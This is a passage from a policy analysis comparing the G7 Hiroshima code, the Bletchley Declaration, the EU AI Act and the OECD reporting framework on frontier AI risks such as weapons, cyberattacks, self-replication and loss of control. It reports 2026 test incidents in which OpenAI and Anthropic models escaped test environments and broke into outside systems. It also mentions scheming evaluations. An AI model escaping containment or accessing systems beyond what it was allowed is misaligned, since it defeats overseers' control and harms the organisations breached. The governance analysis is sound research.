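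Officials saw early signs of three relevant abilities: manipulating people, breaking into computers, and "autonomous replication and adaptation". As evidence of manipulation, they cited an experiment in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated model and afterwards agreed with its opinion considerably more often. They wrote that no existing system could replicate autonomously, though some could perform parts of the task. They called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

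British officials treated self-replication mainly as part of loss of control. The code includes some of the abilities described in this paper, but not the paper's argument for why they matter.

### Guests and roundtables

About 150 people attended the summit. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the declaration, and nine of those countries, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or GPAI, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. British officials used this to explain why the world needed another forum, saying that the existing ones either focused on other aspects of AI governance or consisted of advanced economies.

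Inviting China was controversial. A week before the summit, LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reported that China had accepted, but that British ministers were still waiting to see whether its officials would come. Chinese officials did attend, as did the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. Of the 40 companies and related organisations on the guest list, 20 were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

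China's presence at the summit probably limited what governments could discuss. CSIS observes that the talks on cybersecurity seem to have covered only threats from non-state actors, while many specialists in Washington worried about China itself. The G7, which does not include China, did not face this limit, and its item on weapons covers states as well as non-state actors.

Participants spent the first day in eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what developers, governments, international bodies and scientists should do. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives the main points of each:

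- **Misuse.** Under Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, participants concluded that models such as GPT-4 made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons, and that the risk would grow.
- **Unpredictable advances.** Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired this session. Participants noted that nobody can withdraw an openly released model after discovering that it is dangerous.
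- **Loss of control.** Under Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, participants agreed that current systems were relatively easy to control and posed no existential risk. They did not think the evidence could rule out such a risk from future systems, and suggested that it might justify restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause.
- **Effects on society.** Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute chaired the session on crime, elections and inequality, where participants called known harms "an existential threat to democracy", human rights and equality.

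One of the four sessions on risk covered present harms, although according to the introduction, they belonged elsewhere. The scientists' session was perhaps the boldest. Its participants wanted AI systems to have off switches that nobody could remove, and thought vendors should have to prove the systems safe.

### The declaration's passages on risk

The governments agreed on their joint text on the first day, and the UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration covers everyday uses of AI before frontier models. The governments wrote that they needed to address human rights, fairness, bias and privacy in housing, employment, health and justice, along with the risk of deceptive content, and called all of these issues "critically important".

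The Bletchley Declaration names two sources of danger from frontier AI: "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means that a system pursues what people actually want. The governments were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying other risks, such as disinformation. In the strongest sentence of the text, they described the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the models' most significant capabilities.

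The declaration refers to "issues of control", which could mean anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system that nobody can stop. People often cite it for the phrase "loss of control", but British officials used that phrase in their own papers, and it does not appear in the declaration. The declaration also does not mention nuclear weapons, chemical weapons or self-replication, and "biotechnology" could refer to a laboratory accident or a weapon. It describes catastrophic harm as possible but does not estimate how likely it is. Twenty-eight governments with very different interests had to accept each word, which may explain the vagueness.

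Most of the commitments apply to states. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, develop policies to address them, support a research network and meet again. They also wrote that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures".

### The declaration and the Hiroshima code compared

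| | Hiroshima code | Bletchley declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the process | discussions on generative AI, including copyright and disinformation | understanding and managing frontier AI risks |
| Members | the G7 and the EU | 28 countries, China among them, and the EU |
| Addressee | developers | mainly states, with one passage on developers |
| Legal force | voluntary | voluntary |
| Weapons | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | only "biotechnology" |
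| Computer attacks | finding flaws, exploiting them, using them in operations | only "cybersecurity" |
| Self-replication | yes | no |
| Control | no | "issues of control" and alignment |
| Largest harm | a whole city, field or community | "catastrophic" harm |
| Societal harms | on the same list as weapons | in a separate paragraph from frontier risks |
| Instructions on testing | what to test for, when, where and by whom | test and evaluate |
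| Follow-up | monitoring tools with the OECD | scientific research, later summits |

The code is much more useful than the declaration for designing tests. A safety team would learn from the declaration only that it should evaluate its model for misuse and problems of control, but it could use the code to draw up a list of tests and decide when to run them and who should take part.

The Bletchley Declaration is more useful than the G7 texts for understanding what governments feared. In it, they wrote plainly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that the cause might be a failure of control with no malicious person involved. The G7 published no comparable statement in 2023.

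This difference may partly reflect the purpose of each text rather than how concerned governments were. A company can test for self-replication, but "issues of control" is too broad to test for directly, so it suits a declaration better than a checklist. Governments can also sign an alarming sentence more easily when nobody has to act on it. But the G7 could easily have mentioned control in the code's preamble, where companies would not have had to test for it.

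*G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, an article in the Australian publication Information Age, called the code's items on self-replication and weapons a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does. This overstates the code, in which the worst stated outcome affects up to an entire city. The description would fit the Bletchley declaration better, though even there the governments wrote "catastrophic", not "existential".

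The two texts also differ on specialised systems. The Bletchley declaration covers "specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, and the British discussion paper gives models for bioengineering as an example. The paper adds that biological design tools can already help engineer agents with chosen combinations of properties, and that developers often release these tools openly, which makes safeguards difficult. The G7 code does not mention such systems. A protein-design model might count as generative AI, but a developer could reasonably argue that the G7 did not have it in mind.

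### Institutions that followed the summit

The British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute that week. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, Michael Frank describes different jobs for the two. The American institute, part of the standards agency NIST, would turn existing guidance on AI risk into practical tests and technical advice for regulators. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, would do research and test new models itself. Seven leading laboratories agreed to let it test their next models before release.

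This filled a gap in the G7 code, which had asked for outside testers without suggesting who they might be. By autumn 2024, every G7 member except Germany and Italy had a safety institute, according to the list in Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024). The institutes were not regulators, however, and Brookings noted that they still had to agree on testing standards and on how much risk was too much.

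The summit's other lasting product is a scientific report. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), all the countries present welcomed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, to be written by a group chaired by Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from participating countries. An interim version came out for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and the work continued as the International AI Safety Report. The Hiroshima Process had started with a survey of governments' concerns, whereas Bengio's group had to assess the evidence, which makes its report a much better guide to how serious each risk is.

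At Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become "intolerable" unless they reduced it. Brookings found these commitments less specific than the Hiroshima code (which it mislabels an OECD code) on red-teaming, watermarks and public reports, but the code has no thresholds. The two are most useful together because the code lists dangers for a company to look for, and the Seoul commitments require it to decide in advance which results it will not accept.

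The Seoul signatories from outside the G7 included the Chinese company Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. China's government attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign its declaration. Brookings suggests this may be because China saw the process as too Western.

The summits soon widened their focus beyond frontier risks. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that the leaders at Seoul discussed safety, innovation and inclusivity.

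Several stricter proposals made at Bletchley had no immediate result. The chair's summary mentions suggestions that developers should have to prove some models safe before deployment, that governments should test models early in training, and that any AI in critical infrastructure should have an "infallible off-switch". All three go further than the G7 code, which sets no condition for stopping.

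### How each influenced the other

The White House commitments of July 2023, which supplied most of the G7's list, came more than three months before the summit but after the British had announced it. The Biden administration wrote in the preface to its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that it wanted the commitments to "support and complement" both the Hiroshima Process and the British summit, so American officials were preparing for both at once. If an idea appears in both the code and the declaration, it may have come from Washington, without either group of drafters copying the other.

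Inflection AI, one of the seven original signatories of the White House commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on those and other existing commitments.

The code does not use the British terms "frontier" or "loss of control", which suggests that the summit did not strongly influence it. Britain was one of the governments negotiating the code, and three of the five objectives it published for the summit on 4 September mention frontier AI. Either Britain did not ask for the terms to be included or the other governments refused to include them.

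One phrase in the G7 text may have come from Britain. The G7 added "non-state actors" to the American item on weapons, and the British introduction to the summit also mentions "misuse of models by non-state actors". However, the phrase is common in arms control, so any of the governments could have suggested it.

The G7's influence on the Bletchley declaration is easier to see, though modest. At Bletchley, the governments noted the relevance of cooperation on "common principles and codes of conduct", the same two kinds of document that the G7 had published two days earlier. They did not name the G7, perhaps because China, India and Brazil did not want to endorse the work of a group they did not belong to.

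Britain could be more direct in the chair's summary, which it issued in its own name. It welcomed both Hiroshima texts by name and reported that participants expected them to "establish a baseline for developers at the forefront of AI". The summit's introduction had instead placed the Hiroshima Process among efforts on other harms. The most likely reason for the change is that the code now existed and its first action dealt partly with frontier risks.

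Japanese officials used the summit to promote the Hiroshima Process. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, who joined online, referred to the G7 statement of 30 October (The Japan Times, 2023). Takuo Komori, a vice-minister at the communications ministry, discussed how to take the process forward with British, Italian, American and Australian officials (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo’s Participation*, 2023). In the ministerial session, whose agenda included frontier risks, he presented a Japanese translation app. At the AI Seoul Summit the following May, Kishida called the Seoul and Hiroshima initiatives complementary and said more international discussion of AI safety was essential to get developers to apply the code (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Prime Minister Kishida’s Participation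 in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session*).

The European Commission's president gave the Hiroshima Process more credit in her speech to the summit, *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023). She said she had earlier thought of an expert body like the UN's climate panel, but debate since then in forums such as "our G7 Hiroshima process" had made it clearer what governments needed to do. She listed independent scientists with the means to evaluate AI systems, international testing standards, routine reporting of serious incidents, and an alert system. The code covers standards and incident reports, so her claim is plausible, but she did not connect the Hiroshima talks with any particular risk.

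British officials also described the processes as compatible, presenting the new research network in the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) as a complement to work at the G7 and elsewhere. Such remarks are weak evidence of compatibility, because no government that belonged to both processes would have admitted that one duplicated the other. A policymaker who knew several of the international talks gave CSIS a more informative account, in which the code was meant to establish a common language among like-minded allies, who would later bring in other countries and discuss more ambitious rules.

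The same governments, and some of the same people, worked on the Hiroshima process and the Bletchley summit in the same weeks. Von der Leyen had joined the G7 leaders' statement three days before she spoke at Bletchley. Ideas could therefore have passed between the two in conversation without leaving a trace in the texts.

### The dispute over present harms

US Vice-President Kamala Harris publicly challenged the summit's priorities the day before she attended it, in a speech at the American embassy in London, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She called cyberattacks and biological weapons made with AI profound threats, but asked whether it was not also "existential" for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or for a family to see a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She wanted "AI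 safety" to include the full spectrum of risk.

Harris used her visit to argue, as the White House had planned, that governments should deal with bias, discrimination and false information as well as catastrophic threats. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023) reproduces a background note in which an official wrote that many people wanted governments to have "an overriding focus on the catastrophic threats".

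The United States was the most likely source of the G7's items on weapons and self-replication, so Harris's speech is a reason not to divide governments into those that cared about catastrophe and those that cared about bias. The American government plainly cared about both. Harris's examples of catastrophe were all cases of misuse, and she did not mention loss of control.

Many campaigners objected more strongly. CSIS reports that civil rights and labour groups feared policymakers were abandoning their causes, and that some saw the summit's narrow scope as a takeover of AI safety by powerful companies. Most of the civil society groups in London that week were not invited to Bletchley, so they met at the British Library. The organisers did invite some critics. The guest list, on a second page of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace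 Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, all known for their work on present harms, but no trade union.

Others objected to the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who in July had called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models ungoverned. This was true of the definition leading companies used that month, which covered only models *exceeding* the best existing ones. The British changed this to "match or exceed", so GPT-4 was within the summit's scope. The definition is still a moving target, because a model can drop out of it once its competitors improve, without becoming any safer.

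The British replied that other forums already covered present harms. In the chair's summary, they added that work on frontier risks did not prevent work on existing ones, and that G7 members had pointed to their Hiroshima projects on disinformation and elections. This reply seems partly right, because the summit does not appear to have displaced work on such harms in the Hiroshima Process. Disinformation was the one risk that every government had named in the G7's summer survey, and the joint projects that the G7 announced a month after Bletchley still included work on fake content.

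The reply is weaker for Harris's own examples. The Hiroshima texts do cover deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation, which she also mentioned. But insurers and police forces often use specialised software that is far less capable than the most advanced AI, so a faulty insurance algorithm or a biased facial recognition system would usually fall outside both the G7 code and the frontier passages of the declaration. Governments left those harms mostly to national law, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe, which was then negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights.

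## The list in European law

The AI Act, which the EU adopted on 13 June 2024, includes all seven risks from the Hiroshima code of conduct in nearly the same words, as well as the everyday harms that governments left to it in 2023. The seven risks are in recital 110, one of 180 numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and give the EU legislators' reasons.

The legislators credited the list to "international approaches" without naming the G7, but there is little doubt that the G7 was the source. The official text, the European Commission's *Recital 110*, repeats the code's mistaken phrase "design acquisition", which makes little sense in either document. It also introduces a new error by omitting the word "which" from the item on computer attacks.

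| Risk in the G7 code | Recital 110 |
|---|---|
| Weapons | drops "non-state actors" |
| Computer attacks | drops the remark on defensive uses |
| Health and safety, including tool use | drops the heading, keeps physical systems and critical infrastructure |
| Self-replication and training other models | identical |
| Bias and discrimination | drops breaches of law |
| Democracy and human rights | same content in a different order |
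| Chain reaction | identical |
| (not in the code) | adds misuse and "unintended issues of control" |

Most of the cuts seem to remove redundant text. A law has little need to list lawbreaking as a risk, and privacy now appears once instead of twice. Removing the reference to defence matters slightly more, because the recital now presents offensive cyber capabilities only as a danger.

Recital 110 combines the G7 list with the Bletchley Declaration's words on control. Its list opens with fourteen consecutive words from the declaration's passage on misuse and control, and the seven G7 items follow in their original order. The legislators therefore cannot have finished the recital before 1 November 2023, when governments published the declaration. Of the three texts, only the recital names both self-replication and control.

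### From a recital to a duty

A recital explains the articles and helps courts interpret them, but it creates no duties of its own. The EU's Court of Justice does not let a recital override an article. A company therefore doesn't break the AI Act merely by failing to test for self-replication.

The duties come from the articles on general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

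This definition could cover many things, so the recital's examples are important. The recital names chemical weapons, so a developer whose model helped people make nerve agents could hardly argue that this was not a systemic risk. A developer could more easily dispute bias, which the recital also names. Small, old models are biased too, so the developer could argue that bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

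*Recital 111*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The British government had used the same phrase to define frontier AI before the Bletchley summit. This may be a second borrowing, though the phrase is fairly natural.

Unlike the G7, the EU also set a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at ten times that amount, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. A developer has to notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of a model meeting the EU threshold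 or of learning that it will, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

Developers of models with systemic risk must then:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (another name for red-teaming), in particular before first putting it on the market;
- assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
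- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

The European Commission's *Recital 114*, where the legislators explain these duties, also seems to draw on the G7 code. It mentions "accountability and governance processes", a phrase from the Hiroshima code's fifth action. It also refers to "internal *or* independent external testing", where the G7 had written "internal *and* independent external". The EU made testing compulsory, but a developer could read the recital as allowing internal testing alone.

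### The code of practice

In July 2025, experts appointed by the Commission completed a code of practice for general-purpose models. It gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. The Hiroshima code of conduct has a similar name but a different purpose. The code of practice's safety chapter is only for developers of the most advanced models.

Some of the people who wrote that chapter had worked on frontier risks in 2023. The title page of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists Yoshua Bengio; Marietje Schaake, who had chaired a session at Bletchley; and Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI. The chapter cites recital 110 as part of the legal basis for its first two commitments. The G7's list is therefore formally, though indirectly, part of what the companies signed.

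Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks under broader headings, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society.

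The code of practice defines loss of control as the risk that people will lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-replication as one possible cause, along with deception, power-seeking, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and the autonomous creation of other AI models. So the experts, like British officials in 2023, treated self-replication as one part of a larger problem. Under the code of practice, unlike under the Hiroshima code, a developer can't reasonably avoid asking whether its model would accept being shut down or might deceive its testers.

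Bias is no longer among the named risks. The first draft of the code of practice, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination, but by the third draft, in March 2025, the experts had moved it to the risks that developers need only consider. The final version places discrimination under fundamental rights, and a company has to analyse it in full only if the company itself concludes that the risk is systemic. Harmful manipulation, one of the four named risks, covers part of disinformation. Privacy, tool use and the chain reaction are not among the four.

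The EU is still concerned about bias, which the AI Act addresses mainly through its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law that amends the Act, puts bias first among the dangers those rules address, but postpones the rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The duties on the most capable models kept their original dates. The AI Office can therefore act on weapons risks and loss of control for well over a year before the Act's main protection against bias takes effect.

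The code of practice also fills several gaps in the Hiroshima code. Companies must define risk tiers in advance, decide which safeguards each tier needs, and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have already reached. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess the model again. They must also take account of near misses, as Shrishak had asked the G7 to require in 2023, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework. The main weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it must justify them.

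A developer can refuse to sign the code of practice, but then has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the European Parliament and Council wrote in 2026 that such codes have "limited legal effect". The binding requirement is still the general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

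### What the borrowing shows about 2023

The EU's decision to put the G7's list in the part of its law that deals with the most dangerous models does not prove that the list was about frontier risks from the start.

This doesn't follow, because the legislators had a simpler reason to use the list. They were finishing a long and disputed law and needed examples of systemic risk, and the EU had just agreed to a set of examples at the G7. They also copied the whole list, including bias and disinformation. Independent experts, not the officials who had negotiated in the Hiroshima Process, narrowed it to four risks in 2025. The reuse would fit an EU origin for the odd item on chain reactions, but it doesn't settle who proposed it, because the EU reused the other six items as well.

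The phrase on control from Bletchley is better evidence. The legislators would have had less reason to add it if they had thought that the self-replication item already covered loss of control. They may only have wanted to mention both international texts, but the addition suggests that people who read the G7's list closely within months of its publication found something missing.

The list's legal weight is also mostly European. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. They report disagreement about how much this matters elsewhere. Some think companies can sell the same model everywhere and just give Europeans more paperwork. Others think European rules become the baseline everywhere, because the code of practice applies to the model itself and making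 a separate version for each market costs too much. The second view seems right about testing at least, because a developer that has tested a model for Europe already has the results when it sells the model elsewhere.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties took effect, it has to wait until August 2027, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, from the Portuguese trade agency AICEP.

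The AI Office can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's approach had been very cooperative until then. His firm represents AI companies before the office, so he has seen this at first hand.

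The first serious test of the law concerns control and computer attacks. During tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU Threatens AI Providers with Model Recall") that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September it was "high time" for such companies to get their models under control, and added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

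Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In its first requests to leading developers, the office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Publicly, the Commission said it had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. It had announced no fine or recall.

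The Commission's main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers therefore doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission has some support in Recital 110, where the legislators wrote that systemic risks can arise over a model's entire life. The code of practice is more explicit and includes development before a model goes on sale.

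If the lawyers are right, the voluntary G7 text would cover the incidents better than binding European law. In 2023 the G7 asked developers to test "in secure environments", and in both incidents the test environment failed.

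## What developers report about the listed risks

The G7 relies on the reporting framework, a questionnaire that the OECD runs, to learn how companies apply the Hiroshima code of conduct. Companies describe how they find and reduce the risks of their AI systems, and the OECD publishes the answers online. The G7 has no body that can demand information from developers, as the EU's AI Office can.

The G7 promised monitoring tools when it published the code. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a page on the British government's website, says G7 officials asked the OECD to develop them during Italy's presidency. After a pilot in the summer of 2024, the OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, according to *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

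Participation is voluntary, and the OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports before publishing them. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) notes that a listing does not endorse a company's practices or certify that the company complies with the code.

The G7 set no penalty for declining to take part or for giving few details. A false answer is riskier, because companies had to confirm in the first version that their information was accurate and truthful to the best of their knowledge, and the US Federal Trade Commission can punish deceptive business practices. But a company does not deceive anyone by describing its bias tests at length and leaving out weapons risks.

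### The questions of 2025

The first version of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework had 39 questions, nearly all of them open-ended, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The questions cover risk identification, risk management and security, public reporting, governance, the labelling of AI-generated content, research, and benefits to society.

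None of the questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* mentions CBRN weapons, cyberattacks carried out with AI, self-replication or loss of control. The OECD asked by name about harmful bias, discrimination, privacy, intellectual property, human rights and disinformation. Its several cybersecurity questions concern the protection of a company's own systems, including its model weights, so a developer could answer all of them without considering whether its model helps attackers.

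The OECD gave companies some room to discuss severe risks by asking how they define "unreasonable risks", how they look for misuse and how they work with others on "systemic risks". A developer could respond to any of these questions by describing tests of whether its models help with biological weapons, but it could also answer them without ever having considered the subject.

The omission probably wasn't deliberate. The OECD built the questionnaire around the code's eleven actions, and the seven risks are a detail within the first. It also wanted answers from companies that only use AI models, and a question about nerve agents would seem strange to them. But the list of seven risks is the most specific part of the code, and the G7's own monitoring tool omits the items on weapons and self-replication.

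### The first reports

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. More arrived later, so the totals given for this round vary. The OECD's September 2025 analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 organizations. Bogen and colleagues studied 24, and 25 had reported by the end of the year.

Of the 24 organizations, nine were Japanese and seven American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. The group included some of the leading developers, but also telephone companies, IT consultancies and a preparatory school in South Korea.

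According to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), the OECD found that larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing systemic and society-wide risks. Smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and gave information directly to clients in their contracts. This is to be expected, since a small firm selling one product can see most of the ways it might fail. The reports most relevant to catastrophic risk therefore come from a handful of companies.

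The reports are hard to compare. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) attributes their wide variation partly to the unstructured questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues found that the reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Eight organizations wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users of it, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. Several organizations marked questions "not applicable".

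OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how much information a company could volunteer. When the OECD asked how it classifies risks, OpenAI described its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy with capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further.

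OpenAI's answers touch on three of the subjects missing from the questions:

- **Weapons and cyberattacks.** OpenAI considers whether its models could "assist with cyber or chemical and biological attacks", and tests them for this. It mentions nuclear and radiological risks only in passing, as part of its research on measuring CBRN risks.
- **Autonomy.** OpenAI tests for "model autonomy" but does not mention self-replication in its answers on identifying risks. It let METR, the successor of the team that had tested GPT-4 for replication, test its o1 model on autonomous tasks and AI research.
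- **Control.** OpenAI lists "system oversight and control" as a risk, but explains it as inadequate human involvement or unclear rules on whom to alert. That is a failure of company procedure. A model that resists its overseers is a different problem, and OpenAI comes closer to it by citing tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. Apollo Research, an outside laboratory, ran those tests.

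These answers mostly describe methods. Readers have to follow links to OpenAI's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, to find a model's scores. OpenAI answered the OECD's question about systemic risks even less directly, discussing child protection and election integrity before mentioning CBRN research.

OpenAI's answer about secure testing looks weaker now that its models have broken out of a test environment, in the summer of 2026. The company listed restricted access for authorised users, audit logs and monitoring, partly to prevent leaks of sensitive material. These measures mainly control which people can get in. The framework has no reviewers; a reviewer might have asked in 2025 what would stop a model from getting out.

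Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on the same day, mostly refers readers to other pages, and for nearly every question about risk it refers them to the Transparency Hub on Anthropic's website. The report mentions the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (its policy on capability thresholds) and an agreement with other frontier developers to share information about threats. The report itself does not name any risk from weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy.

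Anthropic had been testing whether its models could help with biological weapons since at least early 2023, but a reader who compared only the text of the two reports would conclude that OpenAI worried about such weapons and Anthropic did not. About a third of the first 24 reports relied heavily on links. Links to a company's website can be more useful than a summary because the company can keep the pages up to date, but that also makes them a poor record of what the company was claiming in April 2025.

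### Version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched a second version on 28 May 2026, alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. To encourage more small and medium-sized firms to take part, it replaced many open questions with lists of answers to tick, often with space for an explanation. Organizations now also state whether they develop models, develop applications or only use AI, and can focus on the questions for that role.

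The OECD's first question in its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is how an organization defines or classifies AI risks. It offers five answers to tick. One is that the organization sets capability thresholds and requires extra safeguards once a model reaches them. The OECD's examples are dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, cyberattacks and "dangerous advanced autonomy capabilities".

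This is a clear improvement, and it covers thresholds, which the code lacks. But a company with a threshold for cyberattacks alone would tick the same box as one with thresholds for all three. The box also records only what kind of policy a company has, not whether any of its models has come near a threshold.

In a follow-up question, the OECD asks how an organization decides when a severe risk would become "unreasonable" without adequate measures. It also invites examples of situations in which the organization's own systems could pose "unreasonable or intolerable risk". The word "intolerable" echoes the 2024 Seoul commitments, which the OECD cites in a note to the question. Real examples would show readers which of the seven risks each developer takes seriously. But the OECD made the examples optional, and an organization without formal thresholds can describe its general decision-making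 instead.

Several other changes bear on severe risks. The OECD now asks:

- who in an organization can approve the release of a model, and what evidence and safeguards they need, which nobody had required of the companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023;
- whether a national AI safety institute takes part in testing;
- how the organization finds risks from AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision, and from several agents interacting;
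- whether tests take place without access to outside networks, a precaution that the OECD listed before the incidents of summer 2026;
- how it ensures the quality and fairness of its data, with the removal of harmful content from training data as one example. The G7 had dropped a similar request from its guiding principles in October 2023.

The table compares the code's list with the entire first questionnaire and with version 2.0's section on identifying and evaluating risks.

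| Risk | Version 1 | Version 2.0, section on identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | no mention | CBRN, as an example in a response option |
| Computer attacks | only attacks on the company's own systems | cyberattacks, in the same option |
| Health, safety and infrastructure | "safety" in general | "safety" in general, and tool use by agents |
| Self-replication | no mention | only "autonomy capabilities" |
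| Bias and discrimination | yes | fairness and vulnerable groups |
| Democracy, human rights and privacy | yes, including disinformation | assessments of fundamental rights and data protection |
| Chain reaction | "systemic risks" | "potentially cascading" economic and social effects |
| Loss of control (not in the code) | no mention | no mention |

Self-replication is still the listed risk that a developer can most easily overlook. "Autonomy" could include it, but could equally mean that a model works for hours on a programming task without help, which many companies now sell as a feature.

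### Who reported in 2026

The OECD published 31 reports under the new version on 2 October 2026 and added four in November. Sixteen of the 31 organizations had also reported in 2025. Organizations from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, submitted no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, including one of the November additions. No organization from Britain or Italy is on the list in either year.

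OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere are on the October list, and Google apparently is too. Several other important developers are missing:

- **Amazon** reported in 2025 and pledged in May 2026 to use the new version, but no new report had appeared by 19 November.
- **Mistral AI**, the leading French developer, made the same pledge and has never reported.
- **Meta** and **SpaceX**, whose AI division makes the Grok models, have not reported in either round.
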